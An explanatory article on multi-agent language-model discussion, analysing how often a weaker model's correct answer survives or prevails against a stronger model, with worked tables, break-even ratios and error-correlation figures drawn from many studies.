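# When a weaker language model is right and a stronger one is wrong: does the right answer survive discussion?

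## What counts as a weaker model's correct dissent surviving?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write answers to questions. Since about 2023, researchers have often given one question to several models, or to several copies of the same model, and let each read the others' answers before the group settles on a joint answer. The field calls this multi-agent debate, though "discussion" describes it better because the models usually aren't assigned opposing sides. Researchers hope that models will catch mistakes in each other's working.

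In a group of models, the one with the worse record on a task sometimes answers a question correctly when the better one gets it wrong. That right answer is the weaker model's *correct dissent*. Discussion can spread it to the rest of the group or eliminate it, and the measured frequency of each outcome depends heavily on what one counts.

### The discussion procedure

Many later experiments follow a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out. In its usual present form it runs like this:

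1. Each model receives the question and answers it alone, with its reasoning written out. These independent answers make up *round 0*.
2. Software pastes every model's response into a new message for the others. Each model then has before it the question, its own last response and everyone else's, with an instruction to use the other solutions as advice and give an updated answer.
3. All the models revise at the same moment, working from the previous round's text, so nobody goes first. This repeats for a number of rounds that the experimenter fixed beforehand.
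4. The answer that most models give in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds. On 100 grade-school maths problems, a single copy got 77% right, copies that voted without discussion got 81%, and copies that discussed got 85%. They treated majority voting as a competing method and reported that the copies almost always converged on one answer anyway, whereas Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, make a closing vote part of the procedure. The papers also number rounds differently. The illustrations in Du and colleagues label the independent answers "Round 1", while Wynn and colleagues start from 0 and then run two rounds of revision.

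The experimental setup has changed little since. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, still use three copies of one model and three rounds of revision, but they add a useful control. Because a model may change its answer when it simply gets the same question again, they also run a version with the same number of rounds in which each copy receives the same message with the other responses deleted. Only the difference between the two versions' results is the effect of reading the other responses.

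Groups of different models (*mixed panels*, as opposed to *same-model panels*) have been used since the procedure was introduced. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 maths problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the pair 17. The gain is encouraging, but the total doesn't show how many of the 17 began with Bard right and ChatGPT wrong. Some of the gain may come from problems that both models first got wrong, as in the one exchange the paper prints, where ChatGPT then reaches the right answer.

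### Stronger and weaker

A model is *stronger* or *weaker* only relative to a task. The stronger model is the one with the higher accuracy when each answers the same questions alone (its *solo accuracy*), regardless of size, price or reputation. The *capability gap* is the difference between the two scores. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) ran each model alone on 100 logic puzzles of the kind the teams would later discuss, and sorted the models into high, medium and low performers before forming any teams.

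Which model is stronger can change from one task to the next. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the best single choice across all the tests was Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did best on GSM8K, the standard set of grade-school maths problems, when its prompt included worked examples. In a team of those two, the stronger member could therefore be different for science questions than for maths problems. The ranking can also be unclear within one task. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) tested two models on yes/no questions about cause and effect. Qwen3 scored 84% on the full set of 10,112 questions, and a DeepSeek-R1 model scored 78%. On a separate sample of 250 of the easiest questions, with a different prompt, Qwen3 got 223 right and DeepSeek-R1 got 225, which is effectively a tie.

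Even a reliable ranking is an average, and an average says little about any single question. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the stronger model gets right and *c* the share that only the weaker one gets right. Questions that both get right cancel out, so

capability gap = *b* − *c*.

The weaker model can correctly dissent only on the questions in *c*, which it gets right and the stronger model gets wrong. The accuracy gap between the models doesn't determine the size of *c*. Suppose the stronger model scores 80% and the weaker 70%. Then *b* could be 10 points and *c* zero, so that the weaker model never has a correct answer that the stronger one lacks. But *b* could also be 30 points and *c* 20, in which case the weaker model is right on every question that the stronger one misses. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about their own gap measure in *Borrowed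 Strength, Imported Risk*.

Real groups of models look more like the case with plenty of dissent. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), picking the right model for each question would beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 percentage points across five benchmarks. To check whether this gain came from lucky answers, the study drew ten answers per question from each of nine models on 5,000 questions and scored each model by its majority answer. The potential gain stayed about the same.

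### Four ways for a pair to end

Suppose a stronger and a weaker model discuss questions that only the weaker model answered correctly at round 0. After the discussion, each model is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and cover 100 such questions.

| Ending | Stronger model | Weaker model | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger model switches | right | right | 40 |
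| Both stand firm | wrong | right | 25 |
| The weaker model yields | wrong | wrong | 30 |
| They swap answers | right | wrong | 5 |

The models can swap answers because they revise simultaneously, and each can adopt the answer it read from the other.

How often the correct dissent survived depends on which model has to end with the right answer. If both do, it survived 40% of the time. If only the stronger model does, the figure is 45%, because the swaps also count. If only the weaker model does, it is 65%, because the 25 stalemates count. All three figures are correct, and an abstract could honestly report any of them.

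The weaker model *holds* if it still gives its right answer after the discussion, and *yields* if it drops that answer. In the example it holds in 65 cases and yields in 35, including the swaps. Its answer *prevails* if the stronger model adopts it or it becomes the group's final answer. Judged by whether the stronger model adopts it, the answer prevails in 45 cases, and in only 40 of those does the weaker model also hold. A better joint answer depends on prevailing, so a 65% hold rate can make a discussion look more useful than it was.

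The endings depend only on whether each model's answer is correct. So on a question with many possible answers, the stronger model may switch from one wrong answer to another, and the case still counts as "both stand firm".

Experiments more often report two broader measures. *Recovery* is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right between rounds, and *corruption* is the probability that a right answer becomes wrong. Both cover every question, whatever the other models had answered, so neither isolates correct dissent. Nilayam and colleagues add a narrower one, *reception*:

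reception = P(model right at round 1 | model wrong at round 0, peer right at round 0).

When the peer is the weaker model, reception is how often one stronger model switches to the peer's correct answer after a single exchange. In the invented cases, reception would have been 45% if discussion had ended after one exchange. Because a model can also correct itself without help, Nilayam and colleagues compare reception with how often wrong models become right when the peer was wrong too. Even with this comparison, reception is the same whether the stronger model copied the answer or followed the argument.

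Overall accuracy can hide nearly all of a weaker model's influence on stronger ones. In one panel, Nilayam and colleagues combined a weaker model, Qwen-7B, with two copies of a stronger one, Gemma-3-12B. Compared with an all-Gemma panel, recovery among the Gemma copies rose by 9.67 points and corruption by 9.25, but their accuracy hardly changed. From accuracy alone, a reader would conclude that the Gemma copies had ignored Qwen.

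Some studies instead count changes in the group's majority answer. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) tracks whether discussion turns a right majority wrong (a collapse) or a wrong majority right (a correction). With three copies of GLM-4.6, discussion collapsed 6 of 152 right majorities and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones, so accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%. This count is too coarse to measure whether correct dissent survives, because a wrong majority may have had one right member or none, and a correction doesn't show which. This panel also had no weaker member, since all three were copies of the same model.

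All these terms describe what models write down. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of models that had given in to a majority and found that the fact behind their original answer was often still represented there, even as they stated the majority's answer. The paper adds that this does not show belief. A model may also never voice its minority answer, as Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, leaving no stated dissent that could prevail.

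### Losing the vote but staying on record

In a third sense, beyond holding and prevailing, the right answer survives if it loses the vote but remains in a log of the discussion, where a person or another program can find it. The usual measure of such a log's potential value is *oracle accuracy*, the accuracy a group would reach if somebody always picked the right answer whenever any member had it.

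*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) shows how far apart the oracle and the group can be, using groups of ten copies of one model. With Ministral, the group got 100 hard maths problems right when each copy revised its own work alone but wrong after discussion. In the first round of discussion, at least one copy had the right answer on 96% of these problems, and most copies had it on 56%.

The log has to include the models' answers from before the discussion (round 0), which take very little storage. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of discussion removes almost all disagreement, and that by round 3 every wrong decision in its panels was unanimous. A system that stores only the last round would therefore have no record of dissent in the cases where someone might want it.

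*Minority Sentinel* (2026) gives some idea of how much such records might be worth. Across six benchmarks, 39.1% of its samples split two against one, and the lone member was right in 25.5% of those splits, which is about 10 of every 100 questions overall. That figure covers both stronger and weaker lone members, so it isn't a rate for weaker models. *Minority Sentinel* then trains a small classifier on the debate logs to decide when to overturn the vote. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) goes further and proposes that groups keep shared ledgers of evidence and caveats, arguing that consensus is a poor sign of a good discussion.

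Staying on record is the weakest of the three senses. A logged answer that nobody consults changes nothing.

### One against one, and one against two

If two models still disagree after discussion, there is no majority, so some rule has to choose their joint answer, and that rule can matter as much as the discussion. In the 100 invented cases, the pair is right 45 times if the rule picks the stronger model's answer, 65 times if it picks the weaker model's, and 55 times on average if it picks by coin toss.

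Vamosi and Forkert's experiment is a real discussion between two models. A random draw decides which model speaks first, the other reads and criticises that answer, and they go back and forth for at most four rounds. If they still disagree, the second speaker's last answer stands. This rule rarely applied, since only 148 of the 10,112 questions ended without agreement. The order of answering matters more for correct dissent, because the second speaker reads the first answer before giving its own and so has no independent round 0 answer. If a weaker model speaks second and goes along with a wrong answer when it would have been right alone, the record shows agreement and no dissent.

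With three models, a plain majority vote usually decides the group's answer. When the weaker model is right and the two stronger ones share a wrong answer, the right answer loses two to one unless a model switches. If the weaker model keeps its answer, the group needs only one stronger model to switch to it, but if the weaker model gives up its answer, both stronger models have to switch. If the two stronger models start with different wrong answers, there may be no majority, and Wu and colleagues hand such ties to a separate supervisor model.

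The result of a majority vote also depends on whether the two stronger models err independently. Suppose that after discussion the weaker model is right in 65% of cases, as before, and each stronger model in 45%. If all three are independent, the majority is right about 52% of the time. If the two stronger models are copies that always give the same answer, they decide every vote, so the majority is right 45% of the time, however often the weaker model is right. Nilayam and colleagues use this second kind of panel, with one peer and two copies of the model that receives the peer's answers.

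The 65% would probably not stay the same in a larger group either. Wynn and colleagues found that models dropped right answers most often when no other member of the group shared them, and less often as more peers agreed. A weaker model reads one contrary answer in a pair but may read two that agree with each other in a panel of three, so its hold rate in pairs is a poor guide to what it will do when outnumbered.

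## How often is the weaker model right when the stronger one is wrong?

Hold rates and prevail rates are both shares of the correct dissents, so how much they matter for accuracy depends on how many correct dissents there are. If only the weaker model is right on 2 questions in 100, a discussion that preserved every one of those answers would add only 2 percentage points to the stronger model's accuracy.

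### One hundred questions

Suppose a stronger and a weaker model answer the same 100 questions separately. The counts are made up, but they resemble some real pairs.

| | Weaker model right | Weaker model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model right | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Stronger model wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The stronger model scores 80% and the weaker 65%, a capability gap of 15 points. The 8 questions in the lower left cell are the correct dissents. At least one model is right on all but 12 questions, so oracle accuracy is 88%. If discussion only passes answers between the models, it can add at most 8 points to the stronger model's score.

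Exactly one model is right on 31 questions, and on 8 of those (26%) it is the weaker one. *Minority Sentinel* found a similar rate, 25.5%, for lone dissenters of any strength. A model that knew only both track records and that the other model disagreed should go with the stronger one. Some deference is therefore rational, and a weaker model that always yielded would raise its own score from 65% to 80%. But it would also lose the 8 correct answers that are the reason to consult it.

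On questions with more than two possible answers, the chance that the weaker model is right when the two disagree is slightly lower than 8 in 31, because the models will give different wrong answers to some of the 12 questions they both miss. Neither model can tell these disagreements from the ones where one of them is right.

### When giving way pays

The stronger model gains accuracy if it gives way to right dissent and loses accuracy if it gives way to wrong dissent. Call the rate at which it does the first *r* and the second *w*. Per 100 questions, discussion gains 8*r* right answers and loses 23*w*, so accuracy rises only if

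8*r* > 23*w*, or *r*/*w* > 23/8 ≈ 2.9.

To break even, the stronger model has to accept right corrections at almost three times the rate it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of the right corrections and 25% of the wrong ones, it gains 4.8 answers per 100 questions and loses 5.75, so its accuracy falls by about one point. If it accepts only 30% and 5%, it gains 2.4 and loses 1.15, so its accuracy rises by 1.25 points.

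In terms of *b* and *c*, the shares that only the stronger and only the weaker model gets right, the condition becomes

*r*/*w* > *b*/*c* = 1 + (capability gap)/*c*.

If *c* stays at 8 and the gap narrows from 15 points to 10, the threshold drops from 2.9 to 2.25. It falls to about 1.6 at a gap of 5 points and to 1 at a gap of zero, where any ability to tell correct dissents from incorrect ones is enough. *c* matters as much as the gap. With a 15-point gap and only 2 correct dissents per 100 questions, the threshold is 8.5.

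This calculation leaves out questions that both models initially get right or both get wrong. Discussion can change those answers too, for instance when a model rereads its own working and finds a mistake, but not because the weaker model correctly disagreed.

### Counts from real pairs

Few papers print all four cells of such a table, but several print enough to work them out. Nilayam and colleagues give the two disagreement cells directly, for pairs of models that answered 262 hard competition maths problems (MATH-hard), the grade-school problems of GSM8K, or 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require a model to chain several facts together. *SLM-MUX* (2025) gives solo scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the score they would reach together if the right answer were picked whenever either model had it. Subtracting one model's solo score from that combined score gives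 the share of questions that only the other model got right. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange and counted which models solved the same ones, using the 193 puzzles for which every model returned a usable reply.

All the figures below compare one weaker model with one stronger model before any discussion. The last column is the threshold for *r*/*w*.

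| Task | Stronger / weaker model | Only stronger right (%) | Only weaker right (%) | Weaker right when stronger is wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard | GPT-OSS-120B / Llama-70B | 38.1 | 2.0 | 10% | 19 |
| MATH-hard | GPT-OSS-120B / Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 2.0 | 10% | 12.6 |
| MATH-hard | Gemma-3-12B / Qwen-7B | 16.4 | 7.4 | 23% | 2.2 |
| MATH-hard | GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-4.1 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 32% | 1.6 |
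| MATH-hard | Gemini-2.5-Flash / GPT-4.1 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 35% | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-7B / Llama-8B | 8.6 | 3.1 | 38% | 2.8 |
| MuSiQue | Gemma-3-12B / Qwen-7B | 21.8 | 10.7 | 20% | 2.0 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini-2.5-Flash / GPT-4o | 21.2 | 2.1 | 27% | 10 |
| GSM8K (500 questions) | GPT-4o / Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.7 | 2.3 | 21% | 2.5 |
| GPQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash / GPT-4o | 23.0 | 22.6 | 46% | 1.0 |
| Puzzles | GPT-6.1 Sol / Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 27% | 1.8 |
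| Puzzles | GPT-6.1 Sol / Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 40% | 2.2 |

In these pairs, the weaker model is right on between a tenth and a little under half of the questions that the stronger one misses. The made-up table's 8 of 20 is near the top of that range. Nilayam and colleagues measured solo accuracy in separate same-model panels, so the percentages for their pairs are approximate.

How often the weaker model is right when the stronger one is wrong depends at least as much on the task as on the models. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash are practically tied on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only GPT-4o is right on more than a fifth of the questions, and only Gemini is right on more than another fifth. On the MATH-500 problems, GPT-4o is right and Gemini is wrong about 2% of the time. On grade-school maths, GPT-4o is the stronger model, so Gemini is the one that could be right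 when the stronger model is wrong.

Thinking time changes the overlap as well. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models at seven limits on reasoning length. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, oracle accuracy was 3.5 to 27.8 points above the best single model's, depending on the benchmark, with the largest gap again on GPQA.

The model that scores higher alone isn't always the better partner, because it may solve fewer of the problems the other model misses. On the puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 139 of the 193 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 solved 127, but Opus 4.8 solved 18 of the 45 that GPT-6.1 Sol missed and Opus 5.5 only 12. Sharma and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 with unlimited thinking and Opus 5.5 at medium effort, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like.

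Some of these correct dissents are luck. Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 twice on about 210 puzzles with identical prompts, and between 9 and 13 puzzles flipped in each direction between solved and unsolved. A second attempt by GPT-6.1 Sol might therefore solve about as many of the puzzles it missed as Opus 5.5 does. On multiple-choice tests, models can also guess correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models GPQA questions without the answer options, and 12.7% of the questions were then missed by every model. The repeated sampling in *The Routing Plateau* suggests that luck doesn't explain all the correct dissents.

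### The break-even tested

Nilayam and colleagues also recorded how often the stronger model dropped its answer after one exchange, so we can check the condition on four of the pairs in the table. Each weaker model again faced two copies of the stronger one.

| Task | Stronger / weaker model | *r* | *w* | *r*/*w* | Break-even | Net gain per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard | Gemma-3-12B / Qwen-7B | 14.7% | 5.8% | 2.5 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
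| GSM8K | Qwen-7B / Llama-8B | 36.9% | 5.7% | 6.5 | 2.8 | +0.7 |
| MATH-hard | Gemini-2.5-Flash / GPT-4.1 | 32.5% | 7.5% | 4.3 | 1.4 | +1.6 |
| MuSiQue | Gemma-3-12B / Qwen-7B | 62.5% | 23.7% | 2.6 | 2.0 | +1.5 |

All four stronger models meet the threshold, so they do distinguish between right and wrong dissent. Their gains are tiny because little improvement was possible. On the maths problems, Gemma accepted only about a seventh of Qwen's correct dissents, and accepting all of them and no wrong ones would have gained it 7.4 points.

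The weaker model accounts for only part of even these small gains, because copies of the stronger model also improve when they discuss among themselves. After Nilayam and colleagues subtract that improvement, the accuracy gains are +1.0, +0.6, −0.1 and +1.2 points, in the order of the table. Gemini gained nothing from GPT-4.1 beyond what it gained from discussion with copies of itself.

### Correlated errors

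If the two models in the made-up table erred independently, the weaker one would be right on 13 of the 20 questions the stronger one gets wrong, matching its overall accuracy of 65%. It is right on only 8, because it is more likely to be wrong on questions the stronger model gets wrong. Researchers call this correlated errors.

In real pairs, too, one model is right on the other's misses less often than it would be if their errors were independent. On the 45 puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol missed, Opus 5.5 got 12 right and Opus 4.8 got 18, whereas independent errors would predict 32 and 30. GPT-4o is right where Gemini is wrong on 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems, against an expected 5.8%. Only the GPQA figure is close to the expected one, at 22.6% against 24.8%.

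One can put a number on the dependence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure known as error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach, and divides by the largest possible excess:

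*k* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In the made-up table, the observed share is 57 + 12 = 69%. The expected share is 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59%, so *k* is 0.10/0.41, or about 0.24. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the same calculation gives 0.29 with Opus 4.8 and 0.55 with Opus 5.5, which is why the older Opus 4.8 is the more useful source of disagreement.

When the models' solo accuracies are fixed, a higher *k* means fewer correct dissents. Exactly one model is right on *b* + *c* of the questions, and the capability gap is *b* − *c*, so *c*, the share of correct dissents, is half the difference between the two. At solo accuracies of 80% and 65%, a *k* of zero gives 13 correct dissents per 100 questions, and the stronger model has to be about 2.2 times as receptive to right dissent as to wrong for discussion to break even. At a *k* of 0.24, there are 8 correct dissents and the break-even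 ratio is 2.9. At 0.5, there are fewer than 3 and the ratio is more than six.

Goel and colleagues refine error consistency, which counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their version counts them as disagreement and also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. By this measure, the mistakes of widely used models grow more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that when a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, it gained more on tasks where the two were less similar. That experiment concerns training, but it suggests that a weaker model's distinct answers contain some real knowledge.

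#### The same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to signal a problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a multiple-choice question. For 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

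This rate covers only questions that both models miss, so it shows how many shared failures look like agreement but doesn't measure the size of *c*. In the made-up table, a rate of 60% would mean that the models give the same wrong answer on about 7 of the 12 questions they both miss. On the other 5, they would give different wrong answers, and the weaker model would then be right in 8 of 36 disagreements, or 22%.

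Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate gave the same wrong answer as other models about 5 percentage points more often, while a shared company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company (7 points) and a shared architecture (8 points) had larger effects than accuracy. Two of the Helm models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

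Larger groups of models can also agree on the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems in the test MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong option out of nine, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models failing a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

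Models also tend to make similar errors when the answer is a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Every model guessed too high on average when the true figure was below a million and too low when it was above a billion, so a second model usually errs in the same direction as the first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

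#### Finding the dissenter beforehand

A larger pool of weaker models is more likely to include one that is right. In Chen's pool of 15 models, the best single model missed 15% of MMLU-Pro questions, and on four fifths of those, at least one other model had the right answer. Choosing models from different companies helped only slightly. The average error correlation on these questions was 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies.

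Knowing which model to trust is much harder. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained several routers, which are programs that predict from the question alone which model will answer correctly. None reliably beat always asking the best model. When GPT-5-mini was given a summary of each model's strengths and asked to choose, it sent every question to the best model. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that existing routers often fail to pick a correct model when only one or a few models have the answer.

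Reading the models' answers gives a system more information, but it doesn't prevent all errors. *OrchSLM* (2026) did this with seven small models and found that, as the models disagreed more, its method corrected more wrong answers but also overturned more right ones.

#### Independent but weak

The obvious remedy is to pair the stronger model with one whose errors are as unrelated to its own as possible. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested this with models acting as judges, picking the better of two responses. On the RewardBench test, six leading commercial models averaged 89% and five small open models averaged 66%. The error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one.

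For a leading judge and a small one with those average accuracies, a correlation of 0.07 implies about 6 correct dissents per 100 questions. The small judge is right on more than half of the questions the leading judge gets wrong, a higher share than for any pair in the table above, but with only two options, random guessing would be right on half of them. The small judge is also wrong on about 29 questions that the leading judge gets right, so its dissent is right roughly one time in six. The leading judge would have to be nearly five times as likely to accept a correct dissent as an incorrect one for the advice to raise its accuracy.

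## How often does the weaker model's right answer prevail?

In early experiments, the weaker model usually gave way. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, had pairs of models debate two-choice questions about everyday causes (the e-CARE test) and physical common sense (PIQA). The models first answered separately. When they disagreed, they spent up to six rounds taking turns to defend their answers or concede. A closing summary settled any remaining disagreement.

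Xiong and colleagues counted how often each model in a pair conceded to the other. Two of the pairs were very unequal. One matched ChatGPT with the stronger GPT-4, and the other matched LLaMA, an early open model with 13 billion parameters, with the stronger ChatGPT. GPT-4 conceded to ChatGPT in 7.6% of their disputes on e-CARE and 10.6% on PIQA. ChatGPT conceded 46% and 47% of the time to Davinci-003, an OpenAI model only two to four points weaker.

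These counts cover every dispute, and the weaker model is wrong in most of them, so a low figure doesn't prove that right answers were abandoned. The solo scores allow a rough estimate of how often they prevailed. Each e-CARE question has two options, so exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. ChatGPT alone was right on about 89 of the 2,122 questions and GPT-4 alone on about 183, and GPT-4 conceded about 21 times. Even if every concession was to a right answer, ChatGPT would have prevailed on only about 24% of the questions that it alone got right. The pair's score after debate equaled GPT-4's solo score, 85.96%, so GPT-4 probably conceded to right and wrong answers about equally often, which would put the figure nearer 12%.

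The same estimate fails on PIQA. The pair scored 2.5 points below GPT-4 alone, a loss of about 46 questions, but GPT-4 conceded only about 35 times. Some of the loss must therefore have another cause, perhaps the closing summary.

LLaMA did better as the weaker model than ChatGPT had, but not because it argued well. It scored about 15 points lower than ChatGPT on e-CARE and was right in only 28% of their disputes, yet ChatGPT conceded 40% of them. Together they scored 74.9%, against 81.5% for ChatGPT alone. According to Xiong and colleagues, LLaMA couldn't assess ChatGPT's arguments and mostly just repeated that its own option was more plausible. The size of the capability gap was therefore a poor predictor of which model would win.

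### One weaker model against two copies of a stronger one

Nilayam and colleagues come closest to measuring the prevail rate directly, because reception covers only the questions on which the peer starts right and the model reading its answer starts wrong. They call that second model the receiver. For each pair of models and each task, they ran four panels of three:

- three copies of the receiver, to show how much it improves by discussing with itself
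- three copies of the peer, to measure the peer's accuracy on the same questions
- two receivers and one honest peer
- two receivers and the same peer, now with instructions to defend a wrong answer

Once Nilayam and colleagues subtract the all-receiver panel's improvement, they find that the receivers' remaining gain beside the honest peer follows a simple formula:

gain ≈ κ × max(0, peer's accuracy − receiver's accuracy) × reception,

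where κ is a fitted constant of about 1.09. Across nine pairings, this product accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gain, while the peer's advantage alone accounts for 77.6%. Part of the fit is automatic, as they acknowledge, because reception and gain both come from the same round 1 answers. A better test kept Qwen-7B as the receiver and changed its peer. Reception measured with Gemma-3-12B predicted a gain of 15.1 points from GPT-OSS-120B, and the actual gain was 16.9.

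When the peer is weaker, the middle term is zero, so the formula predicts almost no gain however often the receivers accept the peer's right answers. It describes the receivers' overall accuracy, not whether a correct dissent prevails. The two differed most clearly on MuSiQue.

#### The MuSiQue test

Two copies of Gemma-3-12B joined Qwen-7B to discuss the 300 MuSiQue questions, which require written answers. Alone, Gemma scored 45.7% and Qwen scored 10.78 points lower. All the models ran with randomness switched off, and each panel ran once.

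In this panel, the weaker model, Qwen, was outnumbered by copies of the stronger model, Gemma. Counting each Gemma copy separately, there were 64 cases in which Gemma began wrong and Qwen began right. After one exchange, Gemma had the right answer in 40 of them (62.5%). When Qwen was wrong too, a wrong Gemma copy became right in only 4.91% of cases.

Gemma's accuracy barely improved, because corruption rose almost as much as recovery. The gain over the all-Gemma panel was 1.17 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +5.0. After four rounds of discussion, the gain was 2.33 points, still not clearly different from zero.

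The 62.5% figure is uncertain because the 64 cases come from only about 32 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%. Strict scoring may also have inflated it. An answer counted as right only if it matched an accepted wording, and Gemma scored 45.7% on this measure but 58.9% on a looser measure of word overlap. In some of the switches, Gemma may therefore have already had roughly the right answer and adopted Qwen's phrasing.

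The 4.91% is also an imperfect baseline. It comes from questions that both models missed, which are probably harder than those Qwen got right, so Gemma would be less likely to correct itself on them in any case.

#### Did the two stronger copies share one wrong answer?

A lone dissenter might fare better if the two models opposing it disagree with each other. Nilayam and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't directly show whether the opposing models gave the same wrong answer, but they make it very likely. The round 0 scores of the all-Gemma panel on MuSiQue imply that the three copies were all right or all wrong on 290 of the 300 questions. On MATH-hard, they were right or wrong together every time. Copies of one model given the same prompt with randomness switched off should produce nearly the same text.

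Qwen therefore usually faced two copies giving the same wrong answer. If the two copies also switched together, the whole panel adopted Qwen's answer on about 20 of 32 questions.

#### The same test on maths

Nilayam and colleagues tested three maths pairings of a weaker and a stronger model. In each panel, one model (the peer) faced two copies of the other (the receiver). They ran each pairing both ways, with the weaker model as the peer in one panel and the stronger model in the other. The table gives reception after one exchange.

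| Task | Stronger / weaker model | Stronger takes up weaker's right answer | Stronger corrects itself when weaker is also wrong | Weaker takes up stronger's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard | Gemma-3-12B / Qwen-7B | 14.7% | 5.7% | 62.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen-7B / Llama-8B | 36.9% | 5.6% | 78.5% |
| MATH-hard | Gemini-2.5-Flash / GPT-4.1 | 32.5% | 13.9% | 83.3% |
| MuSiQue | Gemma-3-12B / Qwen-7B | 62.5% | 4.9% | not run |

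On maths, stronger models adopted a weaker model's right answer only between about one time in seven and one time in three, while weaker models adopted a stronger model's right answer two to four times as often. The two rates for stronger models on MATH-hard are imprecise because each is based on about 19 questions, repeated three times. For Gemma, the 95% interval is 3% to 30%.

The same two models can produce very different rates on different tasks, even when the capability gap is nearly the same. Gemma was stronger than Qwen-7B by 9.7 points on maths and 10.8 on MuSiQue, but it adopted Qwen's right answer 14.7% of the time on maths and 62.5% on MuSiQue. The intervals for these two rates don't overlap.

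Across nine model pairings, Nilayam and colleagues found no significant link between the capability gap and how often a model took up its peer's right answers (correlation 0.25, *p* = 0.52). Qwen-7B took up 62.2% of Gemma's right answers and 60.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's, although GPT-OSS-120B's lead over it was more than twice as large as Gemma's.

Whether the peer is stronger at all probably matters, at least on maths. The share of a peer's right answers that a model took up averaged 28% across the three maths pairings with a weaker peer and 66% across the six with a stronger one. The main exception among the six was Llama-1B, which took up only 17.9% of Gemma-2B's right answers, although Gemma-2B was 23 points better. With nine pairings that share several models, a correlation test could easily miss a difference of this kind.

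#### When the weaker copies are in the majority

Reception follows only the receivers, so it doesn't show whether a lone weaker peer kept its own right answer. But the reverse panels, in which two copies of the weaker model face one stronger peer, do contain a hold rate. Nilayam and colleagues report how often a weaker copy abandoned its right answer when the weaker copies began right and the stronger peer began wrong.

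GPT-4.1 abandoned the right answer in 24% of cases against Gemini-2.5-Flash and 34% against GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen-7B did so in 31% of cases against either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-OSS-120B. Against GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-72B abandoned the right answer 10% of the time and Llama-70B never did, although it was 36 points weaker. The Qwen-72B and Llama-70B figures are based on only about 30 cases each.

By contrast, Llama-8B dropped 84% of its right answers on grade-school maths after reading a wrong one from Qwen-7B, a model less than five points better, even though the other Llama copy usually agreed with it. Across these pairings, the size of the gap between the models is no better at predicting how often the weaker one yields than at predicting how its answer is received. In most of them, the weaker model kept its right answer at least two-thirds of the time, but it had the support of a copy of itself,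 which a lone dissenter would not have.

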